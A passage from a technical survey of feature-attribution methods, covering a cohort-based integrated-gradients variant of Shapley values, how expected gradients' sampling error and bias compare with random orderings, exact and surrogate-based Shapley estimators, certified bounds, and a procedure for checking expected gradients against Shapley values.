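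Their version replaces membership of the cohort with a weight. For each feature $j$, a number $z_j$ between 0 and 1 sets how strictly an example must resemble the explained one on that feature. If $J_i$ is the set of features on which example $i$ is dissimilar, its weight is the product of $1 - z_j$ over $J_i$. With $y^*$ for the outcome of the explained example and $y_i$ for the others, the weighted average is

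$$\nu(z) = \frac{y^* + \sum_i y_i \prod_{j \in J_i}(1 - z_j)}{1 + \sum_i \prod_{j \in J_i}(1 - z_j)}.$$

When every $z_j$ is 0, all examples count equally and $\nu$ is the overall average. When every $z_j$ is 1, usually only the explained example remains in the average. At the other corners of the cube, $\nu$ is the average over a cohort. Cohort Shapley values are computed from $\nu$ at all the corners. Integrated gradients differentiates $\nu$ with respect to the $z_j$ along the diagonal from all zeros to all ones.

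These are derivatives of a weighted average of observed outcomes. They don't use the model's gradient, so the method works with binary features and with models that have no useful gradient. For the same reason, we can't infer from the method's accuracy how close expected gradients is to the marginal Shapley value of a network.

The numerator and the denominator of $\nu$ are both multilinear, but their ratio is not. If the denominator is close to 1, however, the ratio is approximately

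$$\nu(z) \approx y^* + \sum_i (y_i - y^*)\prod_{j \in J_i}(1 - z_j),$$

which is multilinear. At a random point in the cube, each factor $1 - z_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and a product of $k$ such numbers is typically about $e^{-k}$. Suppose there are $d$ features, and each of the $n$ other examples is dissimilar on at least a fraction $a$ of them. The products then add up to roughly $ne^{-ad}$ or less, which is tiny when $d$ is much larger than $\log n$.

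Hama and colleagues prove that the sum of the products reaches $\varepsilon$ in at most a fraction

$$\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\lfloor ad \rfloor/4}$$

of the cube. With 2,000 other examples and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is below 1% once every example differs from the explained one on at least 98 features.

They conclude that the two methods should match closely in high dimensions, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Wherever the denominator is close to 1, $\nu$ is also nearly constant, because the explained example has almost all the weight. The attributions must account for the change from the overall average to $y^*$, and nearly all of that change happens in the small part of the cube where the approximation fails. For example, if 2,000 other examples each differ on 100 features, the denominator falls from 2,001 to 2 in the first 7% of the diagonal.

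A small dataset shows that a gap can survive in any dimension. Let the explained example have outcome 1, and let there be two others with outcome 0, one dissimilar on the first half of the features and one dissimilar on all of them. The totals for the two halves are:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | 0.583 | 0.083 |
| Integrated-gradients version | 0.535 | 0.132 |

These totals do not depend on the number of features. Requiring similarity on a single feature from the first half excludes both other examples, so a feature's effect on the cohort does not shrink as the number of features grows.

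The difference may be smaller in real datasets, which are more varied. Hama and colleagues examined the next term in the approximation, which involves pairs of examples. For each pair, integrated gradients gives a feature twice as much credit when both examples differ from the explained one on that feature as when only one does, whereas cohort Shapley gives equal credit in both cases. Hama and colleagues expect most features to get double credit for some pairs and single credit for others, so the differences should partly cancel.

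### Experiments with 16 and 1,024 variables

Hama and colleagues first tested the method on particle collisions recorded at CERN. The data had 16 features, few enough to compute exact cohort Shapley values. A neural network predicted the combined mass of two electrons from their momenta, energies and charges. Two values of a feature counted as similar if they differed by no more than 10% of that feature's range.

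The tests score rankings of features. For the insertion score, they required similarity on one feature after another, starting with the highest attribution, and plotted the average outcome of the cohort. The score is the area between this curve and a straight line joining its ends. The deletion score reverses the procedure. Higher scores are better, and these are the means for 2,000 collisions:

| Ranking | Insertion | Deletion |
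|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | 10.213 | 9.176 |
| Integrated-gradients version | 9.726 | 8.835 |
| Integrated gradients of the network | 2.260 | 2.192 |
| Random order | −0.461 | 0.406 |

The integrated-gradients version reached 95% of the exact method's insertion score and 96% of its deletion score. This agreement is an empirical finding that the theorem does not guarantee, because its bound is far above 1 with only 16 features. The scores evaluate feature rankings, so their similarity does not show that the attributions themselves are equal.

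Integrated gradients of the network did poorly because the scores measure changes in a cohort's average, not the effect of changing the network's inputs. Hama and colleagues also ran a version that evaluates the network at hybrid points, where integrated gradients scored 18.289 for insertion and 16.315 for deletion. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of hybrid points, scored 18.535 and 16.752, and both cohort methods scored about 6. On this network, the rankings from integrated gradients and from estimated Shapley values scored within 3% of each other. This comparison is more relevant to expected gradients than the cohort scores are.

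The chemistry experiment had 1,024 binary features, each recording whether a molecule contains certain fragments. The outcome was logP, which measures how readily a molecule dissolves in fat compared with water. Exact cohort Shapley values were impractical to compute, so Hama and colleagues compared their method with random sampling on 2,000 molecules.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
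| Cohort Shapley, 2,049 samples | 0.052 | 0.063 |
| Cohort Shapley, 500,000 samples | 0.149 | 0.179 |
| Integrated-gradients version, 50 steps | 0.318 | 0.637 |
| Integrated-gradients version, 200 steps | 0.330 | 0.664 |

The sampled values are unbiased, but with this many small attributions, their noise makes the ranking unreliable. For one molecule, the attributions had to account for a difference of 1.66 in logP, and the largest was only 0.03. The experiment shows that the integrated-gradients version ranks features better than sampling at these sample sizes. Because the exact cohort Shapley values are unknown, we can't tell how close that version is to them.

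The attributions for that molecule should have added up to 1.6583 but came to 1.6201. Hama and colleagues say the shortfall comes from approximating the integral with a finite number of steps. Most of the change in $\nu$ occurs near the start of the diagonal, so evenly spaced steps cover it poorly. Placing more steps there, each with a correspondingly smaller weight, should reduce the error.

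## The cost of estimating each quantity in high dimensions

An exact baseline Shapley value uses the prediction at every hybrid point, and $d$ features give $2^d of these points. That is 1,024 predictions for ten features, and about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$ for the 1,024 features in the chemistry experiment above. Boetius and colleagues point out that exact marginal Shapley values are #P-hard to compute, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. A method that is fast for every network is therefore very unlikely to exist.

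Sampling can estimate Shapley values without evaluating the model on every subset of features. Each pass draws a baseline from $D$ and a random ordering of the features, then starts at the baseline and switches the features one at a time to their values in the input being explained. The change in the prediction at each switch is one estimate of that feature's Shapley value. A pass takes $d + 1$ evaluations of the model and gives one estimate for every feature.

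A single gradient gives expected gradients one sample for each feature. Backpropagation computes all $d$ partial derivatives of an output together, using a small multiple of the compute needed for one model evaluation, whatever $d$ is. If we take that multiple to be three, the compute needed for 1,024 features, measured in model evaluations, is as follows.

| | One sample for every feature | 200 samples |
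|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 3 | 600 |
| Random orderings | 1,025 | 205,000 |

The advantage of expected gradients is smaller for someone who needs only a few features. One sample of a single feature's Shapley value takes two evaluations, just before and just after the feature switches on, so ten features take 20 evaluations instead of the 1,025 for a full ordering. The advantage also shrinks when a classifier has many classes. One evaluation returns the probability of every class, so one ordering covers all the classes, but each class needs its own gradient. With 1,000 classes, the gradients would take more computation than the ordering. The expected-gradients explainer in SHAP has an option to explain only the top-ranked outputs, which avoids most of that computation.

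### Sampling error and the gap

For a linear model with coefficients $w_i$, one draw of expected gradients gives feature $i$ the amount $w_i(x_i - X_i)$, where $X$ is the sampled baseline. The position on the line makes no difference because the gradient is constant. If $\sigma_i$ is the feature's standard deviation in $D$, the standard error after $m$ independent draws is

$$\frac{|w_i|\,\sigma_i}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

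SHAP uses 200 samples by default, which gives a standard error of $0.071\,|w_i|\sigma_i$. This is 7% of the attribution for a feature one standard deviation from its mean, and 71% for a feature a tenth of a standard deviation from its mean. Reducing the 7% to 1% takes 10,000 samples.

With many features, some errors will be large by chance. If 1,024 features vary independently, the largest error is typically about 3.4 standard errors, or $0.24\,|w_i|\sigma_i$, so an unimportant feature can easily rank above a moderately important one.

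A random ordering gives the same sample, $w_i(x_i - X_i)$, so on a linear model it has the same standard error but takes about 340 times as much computation. Neither method is necessary there, since the answer is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$. Using every background row once, instead of drawing rows at random, would also remove the error. For other models, the slope usually varies along the line, so the random position adds to the error.

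The SHAP explainer can return variances alongside the attributions, although it does not do so by default. They describe how the draws vary around expected gradients, so they contain no information about the distance to the Shapley values. If $s_i$ is the standard deviation of one draw, the mean squared distance from the marginal Shapley value is

$$\text{gap}_i^2 + \frac{s_i^2}{m}.$$

More draws reduce only the second term. For the first feature of $x_1^2x_2$, at the input $(1, 1)$ with independent standard normal backgrounds, the gap between expected gradients and the Shapley value is $\tfrac13$, and one draw of expected gradients has a standard deviation of 1.97. The table compares the errors of expected gradients with those of random orderings, which have a standard deviation of 1.41 per draw.

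| Draws | Expected gradients: standard error | Expected gradients: typical distance from Shapley value | Orderings: typical distance from Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

After about 35 draws, the gap contributes more error than sampling does, so further draws do little to improve the estimate of the Shapley value.

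In high dimensions a biased estimate can still be the better one for a given budget. Suppose that single draws of the two methods have the same standard deviation $s$, and that we can afford $C$ evaluations of a model with 1,024 features. Expected gradients gets $C/3$ draws and the orderings get $C/1{,}025$. Expected gradients is then closer to the Shapley value as long as

$$C < 1{,}022\,\frac{s^2}{\text{gap}^2}.$$

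If the gap is a tenth of $s$, this limit is about 102,000 evaluations, or 100 orderings. If the gap is as large as $s$, the limit is about one ordering. An analyst who does not know the size of the gap cannot tell which case applies.

A completeness check can't reveal the gap between the two quantities, because they have the same total. Passing the check doesn't rule out large sampling errors either. For any single ordering, the changes add up to exactly $f(x) - f(x')$, even if that ordering is unrepresentative. The same can happen with expected gradients. If $f = x_1 - x_2$ and the two features are equal in every background row, each draw has exactly the right total, but each attribution has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$.

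Averages over a dataset have another source of error when they are meant to describe the true relationship between features and outcome. If an analyst substitutes a fitted model for that relationship, the model's errors bias the averages, and drawing more baselines or orderings does not correct this. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, derive confidence intervals for the mean absolute and mean squared Shapley values of the true relationship instead of those of a fitted model.

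### Exact attributions for multilinear functions

If a model is multilinear and we know its terms, no sampling is necessary. Sun and Sundararajan give an algorithm for a product of $d$ features. The Shapley formula for one feature involves $2^{d-1}$ groups of the others, but the weight of a group depends only on its size, so the algorithm needs only the total for each size. Those totals are the coefficients of the polynomial

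$$\prod_{j \neq i}(x'_j + x_j t),$$

where the coefficient of $t^k$ adds up the products with $k$ features at their explained values and the rest at their baseline values. The algorithm multiplies in one feature at a time and updates the coefficients.

In the earlier example of spending on an imported good, the price rises from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. The polynomial for the quantity is

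$$(1 + 12t)(1 + 1.5t) = 1 + 13.5t + 18t^2.$$

Weighting the coefficients by $\tfrac13$, $\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac13$ gives $\tfrac13 + 2.25 + 6 = 8.58$, the same attribution as before.

For each feature, the algorithm takes on the order of $d^2$ steps and stores about $d$ numbers. With 1,024 features, that means about half a million updates per feature instead of enumerating $2^{1023}$ groups. A function with $N$ terms takes $N$ times as long as a single term, so the method is practical for formulas with few terms. It does not help with a neural network, which is given as layers of weights instead of a list of products.

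Gradients can also give exact Shapley values without the list. If no interaction in a multilinear function involves more than $k$ features, the partial derivatives along the straight line are polynomials of degree at most $k - 1$ in the position. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for choosing positions and weights, integrates these exactly with $k/2$ points, rounded up. For pairwise interactions, one gradient at the midpoint gives the exact Shapley values of all $d$ features for that baseline. The spending example has a three-way interaction and needs two gradients, at positions 0.211 and 0.789. Even if all 1,024 features interact, 512 gradients per baseline are enough. Estimates from random positions, as in expected gradients, converge to the same values only gradually. A function with nonlinear additive terms may need more quadrature points.

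### Sampling hybrid points

*A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) uses Owen's integral over the multilinear extension to estimate Shapley values for any model, multilinear or not. For evenly spaced probabilities $q$ from 0 to 1, the method draws random groups that include each feature with probability $q$ and measures how much the prediction changes when a given feature joins. It evaluates only hybrid points, so it also works on tree ensembles and other models with no useful gradient. It does not reduce the dependence on dimension, because one random group takes $d + 1$ evaluations to give a sample for every feature, the same as one ordering.

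One test of the new method used a network that predicts credit card defaults from 15 features, few enough to compute exact Shapley values. With 2,000 samples, the mean squared error was $0.56 \times 10^{-6}$ for random orderings and $0.32 \times 10^{-6}$ for the new method. A variant that pairs each group of features with its complement reduced the error to $0.12 \times 10^{-6}$. Another test used images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels. There were no exact values to compare against, so it measured only how much the estimates varied, and those from the paired variant varied least.

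The algorithm as printed needs two corrections. It adds the feature's value to the masked input without first removing it, so a feature already in the random group would count twice. It also sums over $Q + 1$ probabilities but divides by $Q$, which overstates every attribution of an additive model by a factor of $1 + 1/Q$. The error is 0.1% for the 1,000 probabilities used to test the algorithm, but 10% for ten. Liu and colleagues note that the method is biased and that later variants remove the bias. Drawing $q$ uniformly at random is one simple way to do so.

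*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why pairing a group with its complement works well. Any game is the sum of an even part, which has the same value for a group and its complement, and an odd part, whose value changes sign between the two. The even part changes by opposite amounts when feature $i$ joins a group and when it joins the group of all remaining features. These two changes have equal Shapley weights, so the even part contributes nothing to the Shapley value and only adds noise to the estimate, which pairing removes.

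For random orderings, the equivalent is to follow each ordering with its reverse. Each feature in a pair is the last to switch on in exactly one of the two orderings, so averaging the two gives it half of the pair's interaction, which is its Shapley share. If a model has no interactions beyond pairs, one ordering and its reverse give the exact baseline Shapley values. The two orderings share their first and last points, so together they take $2d$ evaluations, or 2,048 for 1,024 features.

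### Gradients combined with subsets

Several methods are designed to move closer to the hybrid points while retaining the computational efficiency of gradients. The best-tested is the block method of Schut and colleagues, which switches on random blocks of features, one block at a time, and came very close to the Shapley values with eight blocks. Each random order then takes eight gradients, or 24 evaluations at three per gradient, compared with 785 evaluations for a full ordering of the 784 pixels in their test.

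Other combinations have a less certain relation to the Shapley value. *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) draws random groups of features and follows a gradient path for each one. With $m$ groups, $d$ features and $k$ steps per path, the method evaluates gradients at $mdk$ points, or about a million for 1,024 features, 100 groups and ten steps. Fanale proves that the numerical error falls as $m$ and $k$ grow, but the method converges to a different quantity from the Shapley value. In a multilinear model, its attributions for an interaction among $r$ features add up to only $1/r$ of the interaction's true size. For the product $x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, they add up to $\tfrac12$, whereas the Shapley values add up to 1. A completeness check does detect this difference.

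In *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) use hybrid points as baselines for integrated gradients to estimate relative Shapley values. They say error comes from sampling only some groups of features and from using integrated gradients in place of the true effect of switching a feature on. A feature already switched on in the hybrid point receives no attribution from that baseline, so the attributions do not add up to the usual total. The printed algorithm also chooses a group size with probability proportional to the weight of one group of that size. With many features, it would therefore almost always choose groups with no features or all but one, whereas the Shapley value gives every size equal total weight.

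### Regression, surrogates and certified bounds

Recent estimators make better use of each evaluation than random orderings do. KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear function to the values of sampled groups, so each value contributes to the estimates for all features. With the right weights and every group included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Newer methods fit richer functions. Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP uses decision trees to find the most important interactions, then fits only the odd part of the game.

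They compared estimators with a budget of roughly 100 evaluations per feature. The table gives the mean squared errors for four of their eight test cases. The errors depend on the scale of the output, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Test case | Features | Evaluations | Random orderings | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 1,440 | 0.00062 | 0.000077 | 0.000031 | 0.000046 |
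| Cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 0.00011 | 0.000032 | 0.00030 | 0.0000042 |
| NHANES | 79 | 5,864 | 0.0035 | 0.00062 | 0.00024 | 0.000058 |
| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank, and in all eight cases its error was at least nine times smaller than that of random orderings. The largest of these tests had about a tenth of 1,024 features. At a hundred evaluations per feature, 1,024 features would require about 102,000 evaluations. Each evaluation computes one value of the game, which for the marginal Shapley value is an average over the background, so 100 background rows would mean about ten million runs of the model. Expected gradients and random orderings avoid this multiplication by drawing a new row for each sample.

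Some of the methods in this comparison simply fit a substitute model and return its Shapley values. If the substitute cannot represent the game, some error remains however many evaluations the method uses, much as the gap between expected gradients and Shapley values does. RegressionMSR removes this error by adding a correction estimated from samples of the difference between the game and the substitute.

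*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) fits a multilinear substitute and stores its coefficients compactly as a network of small arrays. The substitute transforms each feature separately and is multilinear in the transformed features, so it is much more flexible than a multilinear function of the original features. Its Shapley values are still easy to compute from evaluations along the diagonal. For example, $x_1^2x_2$ is not multilinear in $x_1$ and $x_2$, but it becomes the product $ux_2$ if we write $u = x_1^2$. Expected gradients in terms of $u$ and $x_2$ then gives the marginal Shapley value exactly, which is $(0, 1)$ in the example above. When the model being explained is a neural network, the difficulty is finding transformations that make it nearly multilinear.

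On a diabetes dataset, the substitute's attributions had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the exact values, where 1 means they are proportional. Each explanation took 2.8 milliseconds, or 68 including a share of the training time. A regression method with 100 evaluations took 88 milliseconds and reached a similarity of 0.990. Heidari and colleagues also tested synthetic functions of 100 inputs, only ten of which mattered. With 1,000 evaluations, they recovered between 76% and 98% of the important inputs on average, depending on the type of function, but they did not report errors in the attributions themselves. They found that the method can perform poorly where a network's output changes abruptly, and they recommend fitting the substitute to a smaller neighbourhood there.

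*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026), a version for graphs, reached a cosine similarity above 0.99 on molecules with up to 20 nodes. Training makes it slow for a single explanation. In one comparison, the first query on a graph took 198 seconds, against 12 for an exact method designed for graph networks, and it became clearly faster only with about 50 queries on the same graph. FastSHAP, which Stiller and colleagues describe, instead trains one explainer network for many inputs, which then returns all the Shapley values for a new input in a single forward pass.

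Boetius and colleagues take a different approach and compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds. For a given feature, they divide the possible groups of the other features into branches, according to which features a group must include and which it must exclude. They then calculate limits on how much the feature can change the network's output anywhere in a branch, and multiply these limits by the branch's total Shapley weight. If a branch fixes $s$ of the other features and includes $r$ of them, its weight is

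$$\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}.$$

For instance, the groups that include a given other feature have a total weight of ½, because that feature comes before the one being scored in half of the orderings.

Splitting the branches further tightens the bounds until they meet at the exact value. On a linear model they meet immediately, but on a network the number of branches can grow exponentially. An analyst can stop as soon as the bounds are narrow enough. If a well-converged expected-gradients attribution falls outside bounds computed with the same background, that proves it differs from the Shapley value.

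Accuracy may not matter most if the attributions are used only to choose features. Liu and colleagues judged each method by how much a model got worse when they retrained it without the features that method ranked highest. The exact Shapley ranking did best in only one of the four settings where they could compute it.

### Checking expected gradients on a few inputs

An analyst who wants to use expected gradients as Shapley values can measure how much the two differ on a sample of inputs. Both methods should use the same output scale and the same features, such as single pixels or whole patches.

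1. Choose about 20 inputs at random, and draw 50 background rows for each. Use the same rows for both methods.
2. For each row, compute integrated gradients with about 50 evenly spaced steps. Check that the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and use more steps if they do not.
3. For the same row, draw a random ordering of the features, evaluate the model as they switch on, and repeat with the ordering reversed. Average each feature's two changes.
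4. Subtract these averages from the integrated gradients. For each feature, the mean difference over the 50 rows estimates the gap, and the standard deviation of the differences divided by $\sqrt{50}$ is its standard error.

Using the same rows for both estimates cancels the noise from differences between baselines, which is much of the total. For $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the estimated gap of $\tfrac13$ has a standard error of 0.09 with 50 shared rows. With 50 ordinary draws of expected gradients and 50 separate random orderings, the standard error would be 0.34, and we could not distinguish the gap from zero.

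With 1,024 features, about three will differ by more than three standard errors through chance alone, so single features are weak evidence. Squaring the estimated gaps and adding them up would also count noise as disagreement. To avoid this, split the rows into two halves, $A$ and $B$, and estimate everything separately in each. If $\delta_i$ is the mean difference for feature $i$ and $\hat\phi_i$ its estimated Shapley value, then

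$$\frac{\sum_i \delta_i^A\,\delta_i^B}{\sum_i \hat\phi_i^A\,\hat\phi_i^B}$$

estimates the relative squared error, on which a blank map scores 1. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it averages out of the products.

For 1,024 features, the orderings take about two million evaluations, and the gradients add the equivalent of 150,000 more. A small network that processes 10,000 inputs per second would finish in under four minutes, but one that processes 100 per second would need about six hours. With the slower network, the analyst can instead check just the ten features with the largest expected-gradients attributions. For each row and each of these features, the analyst draws a probability $q$ uniformly, switches on each other feature with that probability, and measures the effect of adding the chosen feature to this group and to its complement. This takes 40 evaluations per row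 instead of 2,048, but it will miss features that have a large Shapley value and a small expected-gradients attribution.
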